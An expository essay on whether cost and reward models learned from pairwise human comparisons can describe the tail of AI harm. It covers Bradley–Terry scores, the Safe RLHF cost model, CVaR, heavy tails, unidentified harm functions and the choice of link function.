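# Pairwise human comparisons and the tail of AI harm distributions

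## Harm, its tail, and scores learned from comparisons

Developers of language models need to measure how harmful the models' outputs are. Harm has no natural scale, so many developers ask people the simpler question of which of two responses is more harmful. They collect thousands of these pairwise comparisons and use them to train a second model, called the cost model, which gives any output a score that rises with judged harmfulness. A reward model does the same for judged quality. Developers then use the scores to compare AI systems and to train them.

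Most outputs of a current AI system do no harm, and much of the worry is about the few that might do a great deal. Statisticians call the part of a distribution beyond some high threshold its tail, and the rest its bulk. Preference learning, the statistics of extremes, health measurement and insurance are all relevant to whether scores learned from comparisons can describe the tail of harm, meaning how often extreme harm occurs and how bad it is.

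Two imaginary AI systems show why the tail needs separate treatment. System A causes 1,000 small harms every year, each costing someone 1,000 dollars. System B has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs a billion dollars, and otherwise does no harm. Both cause an average of one million dollars of harm a year (1,000 × 1,000 dollars for A, and one thousandth of a billion for B). But next year A will cause a million dollars of harm, while B will cause either none or a billion dollars' worth. B will probably also have the better record, because its chance of going ten years without a disaster is 0.999 to the tenth power, or about 99%, and its average observed harm would then be zero.

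Measured differences between real models are less dramatic. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to eleven language models and had three language models grade the answers for harm. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly the same mean score, 0.46 and 0.45, but over the worst five per cent of prompts they averaged 3.50 and 3.78, so Claude had the slightly lower mean and the worse tail. This is the only pair of the eleven models whose order differs between the two measures. Abhishek and colleagues warn that sampling error makes some neighbouring models impossible to separate, and that their scores are "ordinally meaningful" but not calibrated to real-world harm.

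### Three meanings of "tail"

That last warning matters, because writers on AI risk use the word "tail" for three different quantities.

Some researchers use "tail" to mean how rarely a harmful output appears. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, consider a model that gives safe responses in a small beta test but reveals dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Their method forecasts such behaviour at up to a thousand times the query volume of the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model, which picks its words partly at random, will answer a given prompt harmfully. The method samples from deliberately unsafe versions of the model and corrects for having done so, which lets it estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues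 (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimate how often undesired behaviour will occur in ordinary use. All three methods count outputs, which doesn't require measuring how much damage each output does.

Others use "harm" to mean how bad an output looks to a reader. The *SHARP* grades and the scores of a cost model measure harm in this sense. A person or a model reads the text and ranks it above or below another.

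The remaining meaning is damage in the world. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most advanced models, uses this meaning. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, a "catastrophic risk" is a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. Severity in this sense is how much harm an event does, measured in a unit such as deaths or dollars, not how often it happens.

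How harmful a reply looks can differ from how much harm it causes. A page of violent abuse looks terrible, but perhaps the only person who reads it is the one who asked for it. A wrong drug dose in a calm, tidy paragraph looks like good advice. The damage either does depends on who reads it and what they do next, which is not in the text. So a developer can halve the number of abusive replies and lower the worst harm scores without changing the chance of an incident that kills 50 people.

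### Quantile, exceedance, CVaR and heavy tail

Suppose an AI system has caused 100 incidents. Ninety cost 1,000 dollars each, seven cost 10,000, two cost 100,000 and one cost a million. The mean is 13,600 dollars.

A quantile is the smallest value that is at least as large as a given share of the observations. The 95% quantile here is 10,000 dollars, because 97 incidents cost that much or less, while the 90 that cost less are too few to make up 95%.

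An exceedance is an observation above a chosen threshold. With the threshold at 50,000 dollars, there are three exceedances, and the estimated exceedance probability is 3%. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) define the corresponding quantity for model behaviour as the probability that some measure of a response reaches a threshold when the prompts come from a stated distribution. One of their measures is response length, which is more a nuisance than a harm, but the same mathematics applies. The expected number of exceedances in N independent trials is N times that probability. If a behaviour has a probability of one in a million, the expected number of cases is 0.01 in a test of 10,000 prompts and 1,000 in a billion requests. The probability depends on the prompts as well as the model. Eshra and colleagues got substantially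 different estimates when they changed the prompt distribution, and they warn against treating their figures as deployment rates.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which insurers also call TVaR, is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5% at the 95% level. The worst five of the hundred incidents cost 1,000,000, 100,000, 100,000, 10,000 and 10,000 dollars, so the CVaR at the 95% level is 244,000 dollars. If the largest incident had cost 10 million dollars instead of one million, the 95% quantile would still be 10,000 dollars, but the CVaR would be 2,044,000 dollars. For the two imaginary systems, the 95% CVaR of annual harm is one million dollars for A and 20 million for B, even though B's 95% quantile is zero.

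Definitions of CVaR differ slightly. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, average the quantiles over the top share, as in the calculation above. Abhishek and colleagues average all values at or above the quantile. The two definitions give the same result unless tied values fall on both sides of the cutoff. That happens in this example, where the second definition gives 127,000 dollars.

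A tail is heavy when it thins out more slowly than any exponential curve. *Insights into Tail-Based and Order Statistics* (2025) states this definition formally. If the chance of a loss above x million dollars is e^(−x), the tail is exponential, and a loss above $20 million is about 22,000 times less likely than one above $10 million. If the chance is instead 1/x² for any x above 1, the tail is heavy, and the larger loss is only four times less likely. Someone who has seen a $10 million loss can therefore mostly disregard the possibility of a $20 million loss if the tail is exponential, but not if it is heavy.

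*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) distinguishes heavy tails from fat tails, a narrower class that eventually follow a power law such as 1/x². The log-normal distribution has a heavy tail but not a fat one. It behaves like a power law whose exponent slowly increases, so both are candidates for describing the same data. The usual way to avoid this choice is to fit a generalized Pareto distribution only to the data above a threshold.

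All of these definitions take numbers as given, and a comparison between two outputs supplies no number.

### From comparisons to scores

The standard way to get from one to the other is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized in 1952. It gives each output a score s and assumes that the chance of a judge calling A worse than B depends only on the difference between their scores:

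P(judge calls A worse than B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which converts a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Statisticians call this kind of curve a link function, and there are others. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, the formula uses only differences, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities.

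To estimate the scores, one picks those that make the observed judgements most probable. In practice this means minimizing a loss, which for a single comparison is

loss = −log σ(s(output judged worse) − s(other output))

The loss is close to zero when the output judged worse has a much higher score, and it grows when the order is wrong.

Suppose 100 judges compare A with B and 80 call A worse. If the scores are equal, the average loss is 0.69. If A's score is 3 higher, the average loss is 0.65, because the 20 dissenting judges add a lot to the loss. The minimum, 0.50, comes at a difference of log 4, about 1.39, where σ equals 0.8, the share of judges who called A worse. Scores of 1.39 and 0 fit the data, and so do 101.39 and 100. The difference of 1.39 is the log of the four-to-one odds among the judges. If all 100 had called A worse, there would be no best estimate, because a larger difference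 would always lower the loss.

A language model can produce too many outputs to estimate a separate score for each, so developers train a neural network to compute the score from the text of the prompt and the response, minimizing the same loss. The network can then score outputs that no judge has compared. Fang and colleagues also point out that no set of scores can reproduce the judgements if judges mostly call A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. Such cycles are easy to imagine with harms as different as a privacy leak, a slur and bad medical advice.

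### The Safe RLHF cost model

Later work repeatedly returns to a design from *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of adjusting a language model to people's preferences. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict in RLHF. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, the fuller answer is more helpful and the refusal is more harmless, so an annotator who can give only one ranking has to trade one off against the other. *Safe RLHF* therefore collected separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained a reward model on the first and a cost model on the second. Agreement between annotators rose from 61.65% with a single combined ranking to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety.

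The annotation scheme comes from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Annotators first check a prompt and its response against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to child abuse, and label the pair safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. Then they rank several responses to the same prompt, placing every safe response above every unsafe one. In the larger version of the dataset, which has 361,903 comparisons for harmlessness, annotators agreed with each other on the safety label 81.68% of the time. They agreed on which response was less harmful only 60.91% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

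Two features of this scheme matter for the tail. Annotators compared responses only within one prompt, so they never ranked bomb-making advice against a cruel joke. When responses were similarly safe, Ji and colleagues instructed them to prefer the one with more objective evidence, a more neutral stance, less legal risk and less ambiguous wording. These criteria mostly concern how a text reads, and the annotators did not estimate how many people might get hurt.

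In the harmlessness data of *Safe RLHF*, the "winner" of a comparison is the more harmful response, whereas in most preference data it is the better one. Cost therefore rises with harm, and a reader who assumes the usual convention will get every sign backwards.

Write w for the more harmful response and l for the less harmful one, C for the cost score, and t for the safety label, which is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. For one pair, the loss of Dai and colleagues is

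loss = −log σ(C(w) − C(l)) − log σ(t(w) · C(w)) − log σ(t(l) · C(l))

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two are classification terms, which push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. They also constrain the constant that comparisons leave free. For example, if w is harmful and scores 2, while l is harmless and scores −1, the three terms are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, totaling 0.49. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the first term, but it moves l to 4, on the wrong side of zero, and raises the total to 4.07.

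Dai and colleagues explain the extra terms by imagining, for each prompt, a response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. Labelling a response with cost C harmful then means judging it worse than this borderline response. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of that judgement is σ(C − 0), which is the expression in the classification term. A safety label can therefore be treated as another comparison, without anyone having to write the borderline response. This fixes the zero point of the cost scale, but not how much worse, in deaths or dollars, a response with a cost of 4 is than one with a cost of 2.

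In the second and third of their three training rounds, Dai and colleagues also added 0.01 times the squared score to the loss, to stabilize training and help the model generalize. This term pulls every score toward zero, and it pulls hardest on the largest scores, which are the ones that matter for studying the tail.

On test data, the cost models from the three rounds ordered 74% to 76% of pairs correctly and gave 85% to 96% of responses a cost with the correct sign. These accuracies are respectable given how often annotators disagree. But they weight every pair or response equally, so a cost model could put the few worst responses in the wrong order and lose almost no accuracy.

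The comparison of systems A and B also applies to how Dai and colleagues used the scores. They first aimed for every response to have a cost of at most zero, but this was hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the expected cost instead. A model that gives 999 responses with a cost of −3 and one with a cost of 50 has an average cost of about −2.9, well under a limit of zero. The training did work by the measure they chose. Annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's responses on the evaluation set harmful, and 2.45% after three rounds. This shows that harmful responses became less frequent, but not how bad the remaining 2.45% were.

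Later work keeps the outline of this design but changes parts of it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains its cost model on the same kind of harmlessness labels, using the Bradley–Terry loss without additional terms, but still treats zero as the line between harmless and harmful. If the loss contains only comparisons, it is hard to see what fixes that line at zero. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) keeps the more harmful response as the winner and assumes that the true cost lies between two fixed limits. This assumption is convenient for proofs, but it bounds the tail before anyone has looked at data.

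*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that a pairwise cost model must give one of two harmless responses a higher cost, and it shows examples of safe responses that such a model marked unsafe. It uses a differently trained cost model instead. The objection seems stronger against plain Bradley–Terry than against the 2023 loss, whose classification terms push the costs of both harmless responses below zero regardless of their order.

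In 2026, researchers still start with the pair of reward and cost models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses them to apply the trade-off while the language model generates text, without retraining it. Chittepu and colleagues reuse the 2023 procedure and the BeaverTails data, but reject the limit on expected cost because it can miss heavy tails and rare catastrophes. They control the tail of the scores by constraining the whole cost distribution, and developers can choose to give its upper end extra weight.

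None of these papers measures the link between scores and harm, which determines whether this is also the tail of harm. Let S be the score of an output that a system produces in use, and H the harm the output goes on to do, in deaths or dollars. Suppose, generously, that the judges' ordering is right, so that H = g(S) for some increasing harm function g. Comparisons give information about S but leave g unknown. Which features of harm can we then recover from the scores: the ranking of outputs by harm, the probability of more than 50 deaths, the 95% quantile, the CVaR, or the heaviness of the tail?

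## What comparisons can and cannot establish about the size of harm

Start with the most favourable case. Judges have compared every pair of outputs an unlimited number of times, so the developer knows exactly what share of people call A worse than B, and the logistic curve is the correct link function. Even then the size of harm stays unknown, for these reasons:

1. The share of judges who call A worse than B depends only on the difference S(A) − S(B). The developer can recover that difference by running the logistic curve backwards.
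2. Harm is H = g(S) for some increasing harm function g.
3. The function g appears nowhere in the formula for the judges' choices. Two worlds with the same scores and different harm functions would therefore produce the same comparisons, down to the last judgement.

No analysis of the comparisons can distinguish those two worlds, so the comparisons cannot establish any quantity that differs between them. The second premise could be wrong, because the output that reads worse may do less damage, but in that case the developer would not even have the order of harms right.

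Economists met the same problem when they studied consumers. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, describe how Vilfredo Pareto and his successors found that they could explain demand from people's rankings of goods alone. Economists call a utility function ordinal if any increasing transformation of it would serve equally well, and cardinal if only its zero and unit can be chosen freely, as with temperature. Baccelli and Mongin call a function "relatively cardinal" if only its zero and unit are free once someone has settled on a particular formula. Another formula might fit the same choices with a different function.

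Bradley–Terry scores are relative in this way. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) gives two equivalent forms of the model. One uses the difference between two items' scores. The other gives each item a positive strength π = e^s, where s is its score, and sets the probability that A beats B at π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)). Three outputs with scores of 0, 2 and 4 have strengths of 1, 7.4 and 54.6. The gap between the top two equals the gap between the bottom two in score, but is more than seven times as large in strength. Both scales predict every judgement equally well.

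### Different tails from the same scores

An example shows how much depends on g. Suppose the scores of a system's harmful outputs have an exponential tail, so that P(S > s) = e^(−λs) for s above zero. A small λ means that high scores are common. Suppose also that harm grows exponentially with the score, H = e^(κS), so that κ measures how fast harm multiplies. An output does more harm than h exactly when its score is above log(h)/κ, and so

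P(H > h) = P(S > log(h)/κ) = e^(−λ·log(h)/κ) = h^(−λ/κ)

This is a Pareto distribution, the standard power law, with tail index ξ = κ/λ. Its mean is 1/(1 − ξ) if ξ is below 1. Otherwise the mean is infinite, and the average of a growing sample never settles because new worst cases keep pulling it up.

In the table, λ = 1 and only the harm function varies. Each function gives one unit of harm at a score of zero.

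| Harm function | ξ | Mean harm | Harm that 1 output in 100 exceeds | Average of the worst 1% | Harm that 1 output in a million exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = 1 + S | 0 | 2 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 14.8 |
| H = e^(0.5·S) | 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |
| H = e^(1.5·S) | 1.5 | infinite | 1,000 | infinite | 1,000,000,000 |

The comparisons behind all three rows are identical. The first two rows also have the same mean harm, but their one-in-a-million harms differ by a factor of nearly 70. A developer who treated the strengths π as harm would be using κ = 1, which gives ξ = 1 and an infinite mean. Rewriting the Bradley–Terry formula would have been enough to turn an exponential tail into this one.

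For any continuous distribution of harm, there is an increasing function g, not necessarily exponential, that produces it from the scores. This g maps the score that 1% of outputs exceed to the harm that 1% of outputs exceed in the chosen distribution, and does the same for every other percentage. For instance, with H = 1 − e^(−S), harm is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ξ is −1. So even a perfect estimate of the score tail doesn't rule out any value of ξ.

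A milder version of this occurs with wave heights. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, fitted an extreme value distribution to weekly maximum wave heights in the North Sea and got ξ = −0.12, which implies an upper limit on the waves. They then fitted the squares of the same heights, because the drag force on an offshore platform is proportional to the square, and got ξ = 0.11, which implies no limit. The height expected once in 100 years was 14.66 metres in the first analysis and 16.27 metres in the second, and the gap widens over longer periods.

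Wadsworth and colleagues prove that raising a variable to a power, such as squaring it, does not change its true tail index if that index is zero or negative, so their two answers differ only because real samples stop short of the extreme limit. An exponential function changes the true index as well. Wadsworth and colleagues estimated the power together with the rest of the model so that the forecast reflects uncertainty about which scale to extrapolate on. That would not help a developer much, because nobody has a formula for converting a score into deaths, whereas an engineer knows how force depends on height and can convert either answer back into metres.

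### What an unknown harm function leaves intact

The rank order of outputs is the same for every increasing g, so the developer can identify the worst output and the worst 5%. The share of outputs worse than a particular one is also the same. If 0.2% of a system's outputs score above a certain set of poisoning instructions, then 0.2% do more harm than those instructions, however much harm the instructions do.

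The developer can estimate the probability of more than 50 deaths if someone can identify an output that causes exactly 50, to serve as an anchor. Without an anchor, the developer can identify the output at the 95% quantile but can't say how much harm it does. Mean harm, CVaR and ξ all depend on g, as does any claim that one output is ten times as harmful as another.

Comparisons can sometimes settle which of two systems is safer. This is possible under first-order stochastic dominance, which here means that, at every score, the share of outputs above that score is no larger for system A than for system B. If each system's outputs are then ranked from least to most harmful, A's output at every position has a score no higher than B's, so it does no more harm, whatever g is. A's mean harm and CVaR are therefore no higher than B's, even though their values are unknown.

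But dominance fails in many cases that matter most for the tail. Suppose every output of model P scores 2, while 90% of model Q's outputs score 1 and 10% score 5. More of P's outputs score above 1.5, but more of Q's score above 3. If harm equals the score, P averages 2 and Q averages 1.4, so P is worse. If harm is e raised to the score, P averages 7.4 and Q averages 17.3, so Q is worse. A system with many small harms and a system with a few disasters will usually differ in this way, and comparisons can't establish which is worse.

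### Pooling scores from different prompts

The discussion so far has assumed that judges can compare any two outputs. In *Safe RLHF* and most later work, they compare only responses to the same prompt, which creates a second gap. Fang and colleagues treat comparisons as a network in which each comparison links two items, and note that an overall ranking requires a connected network. Same-prompt comparisons never link responses to different prompts, so the constant that comparisons leave undetermined can take a different value, b(x), for each prompt x.

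If one prompt asks for a nerve agent recipe and another asks for a cruel joke, judges might prefer a refusal by the same large majority in both cases, which corresponds to a score difference of 4. Scores of 4 for the recipe and the joke and 0 for both refusals fit these judgements. The fit is just as good if we add 10 to both scores for the joke prompt, which gives the joke 14 and the refusal to tell it 10, well above the recipe's 4. These comparisons therefore don't determine even the rank order of responses across prompts, although any increasing g preserves that order.

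Preference training can often work without solving this problem. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that two reward functions rank all language models identically by average reward exactly when one can be obtained from the other by multiplying by a single positive number and adding a constant that may vary by prompt. Every model answers the same prompts, so the constants add the same amount to each model's average.

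Measuring a tail requires pooling all the scores, and the prompt constants then strongly affect the result. Suppose the scores within each prompt have an exponential tail with λ = 1, and the prompt constants independently follow an exponential distribution with a rate of 0.5. The chance that a pooled score exceeds s is then 2e^(−s/2) − e^(−s). For large s the first term dominates, so the pooled tail has λ = 0.5 and ξ doubles. If κ = 0.5, ξ rises from 0.5 to 1 and mean harm becomes infinite.

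In a real cost model, these constants cannot vary freely, because one neural network scores the responses to all the prompts. It probably gives the nerve agent recipe a higher score than the refusal to tell a joke. But that ordering comes from how the network generalizes, and if it is wrong, adding more same-prompt comparisons will not correct it.

Dai and colleagues use safety labels to set a zero point, which supplies part of what comparisons lack. If the imagined response on the border between safe and unsafe is equally harmful for every prompt, the labels put responses to different prompts on a common scale. Unlimited labels would then be enough to determine the harm score of any response that some annotators label safe and others unsafe.

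The assumption that responses at the border of being harmful all do equal harm is a strong one. The annotators apply the same checklist of harms to every prompt, but a response that barely counts as a privacy risk may differ a lot in expected damage from one that barely counts as a weapons risk.

The labels are also least informative for the worst prompts. If every annotator labels every response to a prompt harmful, the developer learns that the constant is high but not how high. Raising all the scores by 10 would slightly improve the fit to the labels, and only the small penalty on squared scores stops them from rising. For a response scored on its label alone, the label term and the penalty balance at a score of about 2.8, whether the response is a slur or a nerve agent recipe.

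*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also objects that ten responses to one prompt yield 45 comparisons but only ten safety labels, so the comparisons outweigh the labels. This objection somewhat overstates the imbalance, because the 2023 loss counts both responses' labels again in every pair, but there are still only ten distinct labels for learning where the prompt belongs on the common scale.

Errors in the constants also worsen a known weakness of limits on average cost, which *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls "safety compensation". If a prompt's constant is 5 too low, unsafe responses to it may look safe, and their understated costs then offset the high costs of unsafe responses to other prompts.

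### Asking people for amounts

Whitfill and Slocum argue that developers must ask people directly for the size of a difference, because comparisons leave it out. They prove that no algorithm can always pick the best language model from any set of candidates if its only data are which of two responses is better.

Whitfill and Slocum's proof needs only two models and two prompts, with each model giving the better answer to a different prompt. Suppose two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt but prefer different models because they disagree about which prompt matters more. Both would produce the same comparison data, so an algorithm must pick the same model for both, and one developer gets the model they don't prefer. Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with a model that corrects a dangerous medical error and a rival that wins on two other prompts through small improvements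 in spelling and style. The rival wins more comparisons even though the first model does far more good.

The theorem is about choosing a model, not measuring a tail, but the difficulty is the same because the weights that the two developers disagree about play the role of g. The theorem is a worst-case result. If one model is better on every prompt, for example, comparisons are enough to choose it.

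Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would hypothetically pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Some labelers instead rated improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The labelers gave more than 25,000 judgements on conversations from the public chatbot-comparison site Chatbot Arena and from a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness by the AI company Anthropic. Whitfill and Slocum reported that stating an amount took about 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better response, so the extra time is a weak objection to the method.

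Whitfill and Slocum then trained one model on the amounts and another on the comparisons, and tested how well each predicted the amounts in held-out data. The model trained on amounts had a 55.92% lower squared error. The amounts were therefore more than noise, and the differences inferred from comparisons were a poor substitute for them. But the test scored predictions of willingness to pay, so the figure does not measure how well either model tracks harm.

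A smaller experiment tested the two methods against a more independent measure, which was labelers' preferences between whole models. Labelers could make this judgment because the candidate models differed on only three prompts. Training on amounts favoured the model labelers preferred in 90% of 401 cases, and training on comparisons did so in 83%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on amounts matched the labelers' preference 92% of the time. Comparisons evidently do well in most ordinary choices, and amounts help mainly when one model is better on some prompts and worse on others.

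After adjusting for differences between labelers, Whitfill and Slocum found that the tails of the amounts decayed faster than those of a logistic distribution. This does not establish that harm has a thin tail. Most of the material was ordinary chat. One high amount, 6.34, was for a question about data structures that one response answered, while the other returned a spreadsheet error message. One low amount, 0.13, was for a more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family". Five people pricing conversations like these had little chance to express a harm a million times larger than usual, and what a person would pay for a better answer is a poor guide to how much a disaster would harm other people.

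Dollar amounts do not remove the prompt constants either, because the labelers put a dollar value only on the difference between two responses to the same prompt. If every prompt had a harmless refusal, the dollar difference between a bad response and that refusal would equal the bad response's harm. But a refusal can do harm, for example when someone asks what to do about an overdose.

### Choice frequencies as a measure of size

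The impossibility theorem, however, assumes that each comparison yields only a winner. When many judges compare the same pair, the developer also learns how large the majority was, and a larger majority seems to indicate a larger difference. According to Baccelli and Mongin, the economist Roy Allen argued in 1935 that acts of choice cannot show the strength of a preference, so an observer would need introspection or questions. Later work on the mathematics of probabilistic choice showed that this was too pessimistic.

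The central result is a theorem the economist Gerard Debreu proved in 1958. *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets* (Ryan, 2015) sets out its two conditions. Let P(a, b) be the share of judges who call a worse than b.

- The quadruple condition: P(a, b) is at least P(c, d) exactly when P(a, c) is at least P(b, d).
- Solvability: if P(a, b) is at least some probability p, and P(a, c) is at most p, then there is an item e for which P(a, e) equals p.

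If both hold, there is a function u for which P(a, b) is at least P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) is at least u(c) − u(d), so larger majorities always correspond to larger differences in u. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, add that the conditions determine u except for its zero and unit. Debreu did not have to assume the logistic curve or any other link function. Choice frequencies can therefore identify a cardinal scale, not only an order.

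Debreu's conditions don't establish whether u itself measures harm. The theorem represents majorities by differences in u, but the same majorities also correspond to ratios of v = e^u, because a larger difference in u is a larger ratio of v. Harm is a linear function of u if judges respond to differences in harm (the first row of the table above), and an exponential function of u if they respond to ratios (the rows below it). The conditions hold equally well in both cases.

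Judges more plausibly respond to the ratio between two harms than to the difference, at least when harm is measured in dollars. If they responded to differences, they would find it as easy to rank a loss of $1,000,001,000 above one of $1,000,000,000 as to rank a loss of $2,000 above one of $1,000. Suppose 75% of judges pick the larger of two harms when it is twice the smaller. Each doubling of harm then adds log 3, about 1.10, to the Bradley–Terry score, and κ is log 2 / log 3, or 0.63. With λ = 1, the tail index is also 0.63. This calculation requires pairs of outputs with known harms, which cannot be obtained from the majorities alone.

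Suppose these judges are replaced with specialists, 90% of whom pick the larger harm when it is twice the smaller. Each doubling of harm now adds log 9, about 2.20, to the score, so every score difference is twice as large as before. High scores become more common and λ falls to 0.5, while κ falls to 0.32. The ratio of κ to λ stays the same because the outputs and their harms have not changed. But the score scale depends on how easily these particular judges can tell two harms apart, so a developer who looks only at the scores will see a tail that stretches twice as far and may conclude that the system has become more dangerous.

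Davidson and Marschak identified a problem with this definition when judges are unanimous. Everyone prefers six cents to five cents and $5,000 to nothing, so the definition, taken literally, makes the two differences in u equal, which they call "intuitively absurd". They quote an old rule from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical quantities, that equally often noticed differences are equal "unless noticed always or never". They suggest excluding unanimous pairs but do not work out the resulting theory. Whitfill and Slocum make the same point about language models, noting that nearly everyone will prefer a text without an obvious spelling error to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Ryan likewise considers it a major limitation of these models that people rarely choose a plainly worse option.

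A defender of the scale could avoid unanimous pairs by inserting intermediate items. They could place a series of slightly worse answers between correct and dangerous advice, each of which 75% of judges call worse than the one before. The dangerous advice may then be 20 steps from the correct advice, and the spelling error only three. This improves the scale, but every step still counts the same, whether it separates one death from two or 1,000 deaths from 2,000, so converting steps into deaths still requires some function g.

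The quadruple condition may also fail. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four cars that differ in comfort and fuel economy. Buyers choose by comfort unless one car is much more economical, in which case they always choose it. Car 1 beats car 2 with probability 6/8, and car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8. The quadruple condition then requires car 1 to beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4, but the probabilities are 7/8 and 1. No single score per car can therefore reproduce these choices under any link function. The paper also cites several experiments in which real choices violated such one-score models. Judges of harm could easily behave like the car buyers, deciding by tone unless one response is a clear threat to life.

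Solvability is most problematic at the top of the scale because it requires an output for every level of agreement among judges, including outputs they can barely distinguish from the worst ones. A system may have produced three catastrophic responses and nothing else nearly as harmful. If judges unanimously rank those three as more harmful than everything else, the comparisons can't set an upper limit on their distance from the other outputs.

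## Choosing a link function and counting the comparisons needed

If 99% of judges call A worse than B, a developer has to convert that share into a difference between scores, and the result depends on the link function. The logistic curve is one option. Shah and colleagues, in the paper with the four-car example, allow any curve F that never decreases and satisfies F(−d) = 1 − F(d). The second condition means that the shares for "A is worse" and "B is worse" add up to one.

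Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, explain where such curves come from. In the model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, a judge's impression of an output is its score plus a random error, and the judge picks whichever output makes the worse impression. The link function is then the cumulative distribution of the difference between the two errors. Here are three versions, with d for the gap in scores and p for the share who call A worse:

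- Logistic: p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), so d = log(p / (1 − p)).
- Probit: p = Φ(d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so d = Φ⁻¹(p).
- Cauchy: p = 1/2 + arctan(d)/π, so d = tan(π(p − 1/2)).

Anyone who picks a link therefore assumes something about how often judges make very large mistakes. Under the probit link such mistakes almost never happen. Under the Cauchy link, named after a distribution with such a heavy tail that it has no mean, they are fairly common. The same three shares give these gaps:

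| Share who call A worse | Logistic gap | Probit gap | Cauchy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 | 31.8 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.09 | 318 |

The columns have different units, so dividing each one by its own gap at 75% makes the comparison fairer. At half that gap, the logistic, probit and Cauchy links predict that 63%, 63% and 65% of judges call A worse, and these predictions would be very hard to distinguish in real data. But the gap at 99.9% is 6.3 times the gap at 75% under the logistic link, 4.6 times under the probit and 318 times under the Cauchy.

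The choice of link function can change the tail index even before the unknown harm function is applied to the scores. Suppose judges compare every output many times with one fixed reference response. Every link then fits perfectly, because the developer can give each output whatever score matches the share of comparisons it wins. If the logistic scores have an exponential tail with λ = 1, the Cauchy scores computed from the same shares follow a power law with ξ = 1 and an infinite mean, and the probit scores have a tail thinner than exponential.

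### Data that could tell the links apart

The reference design fails because it never tests whether gaps add up. Suppose 75% of judges call A worse than B, and 75% call B worse than C. The gap between A and C should be the sum of those two gaps, so the logistic link predicts that 90% of judges will call A worse than C, while the probit predicts 91.1% and the Cauchy 85.2%. Direct comparisons of A with C can therefore show which link is wrong.

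*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) proves a formal version of this. Suppose that for every gap the scores can produce, the data include three responses to one prompt, each compared with both others, where the first two differ by that gap and the third lies a small step further away. Suppose also that these steps cover every small size. Then choice probabilities determine the gaps up to a change of unit, even if the link is unknown, because multiplying every gap by the same number is the only increasing transformation that preserves all their sums.

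The theorem assumes exact probabilities, but in practice they must be estimated from human judgements, which are expensive. Suppose a test has the usual 5% significance (its chance of rejecting the logistic link when that link is right) and 80% power (its chance of rejecting it when the probit is right). It needs about 5,300 judgements of A against C to separate 90% from 91.1%, even if the other two shares are known exactly. Wider steps help somewhat. If each step has a 95% majority, the logistic link predicts 2.8 dissenters per 1,000 judges on A against C, the probit 0.5 and the Cauchy 25. Ruling out the Cauchy then takes relatively few judgements, but separating the other two still takes about 3,000 on that pair.

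Makur and Singh test whether a link function fits a whole dataset. They fit the scores on half of the judgements, compare the predicted shares with those in the other half, and reject the link if the sum of squared differences is larger than in 95% of datasets simulated under that link. They applied the test to votes between chatbots on the public LMSYS leaderboard. Under either the logistic or the probit link, about 10% of random splits exceeded the threshold when they included only a few of the most frequently compared chatbots, and about 60% did when they included 21.

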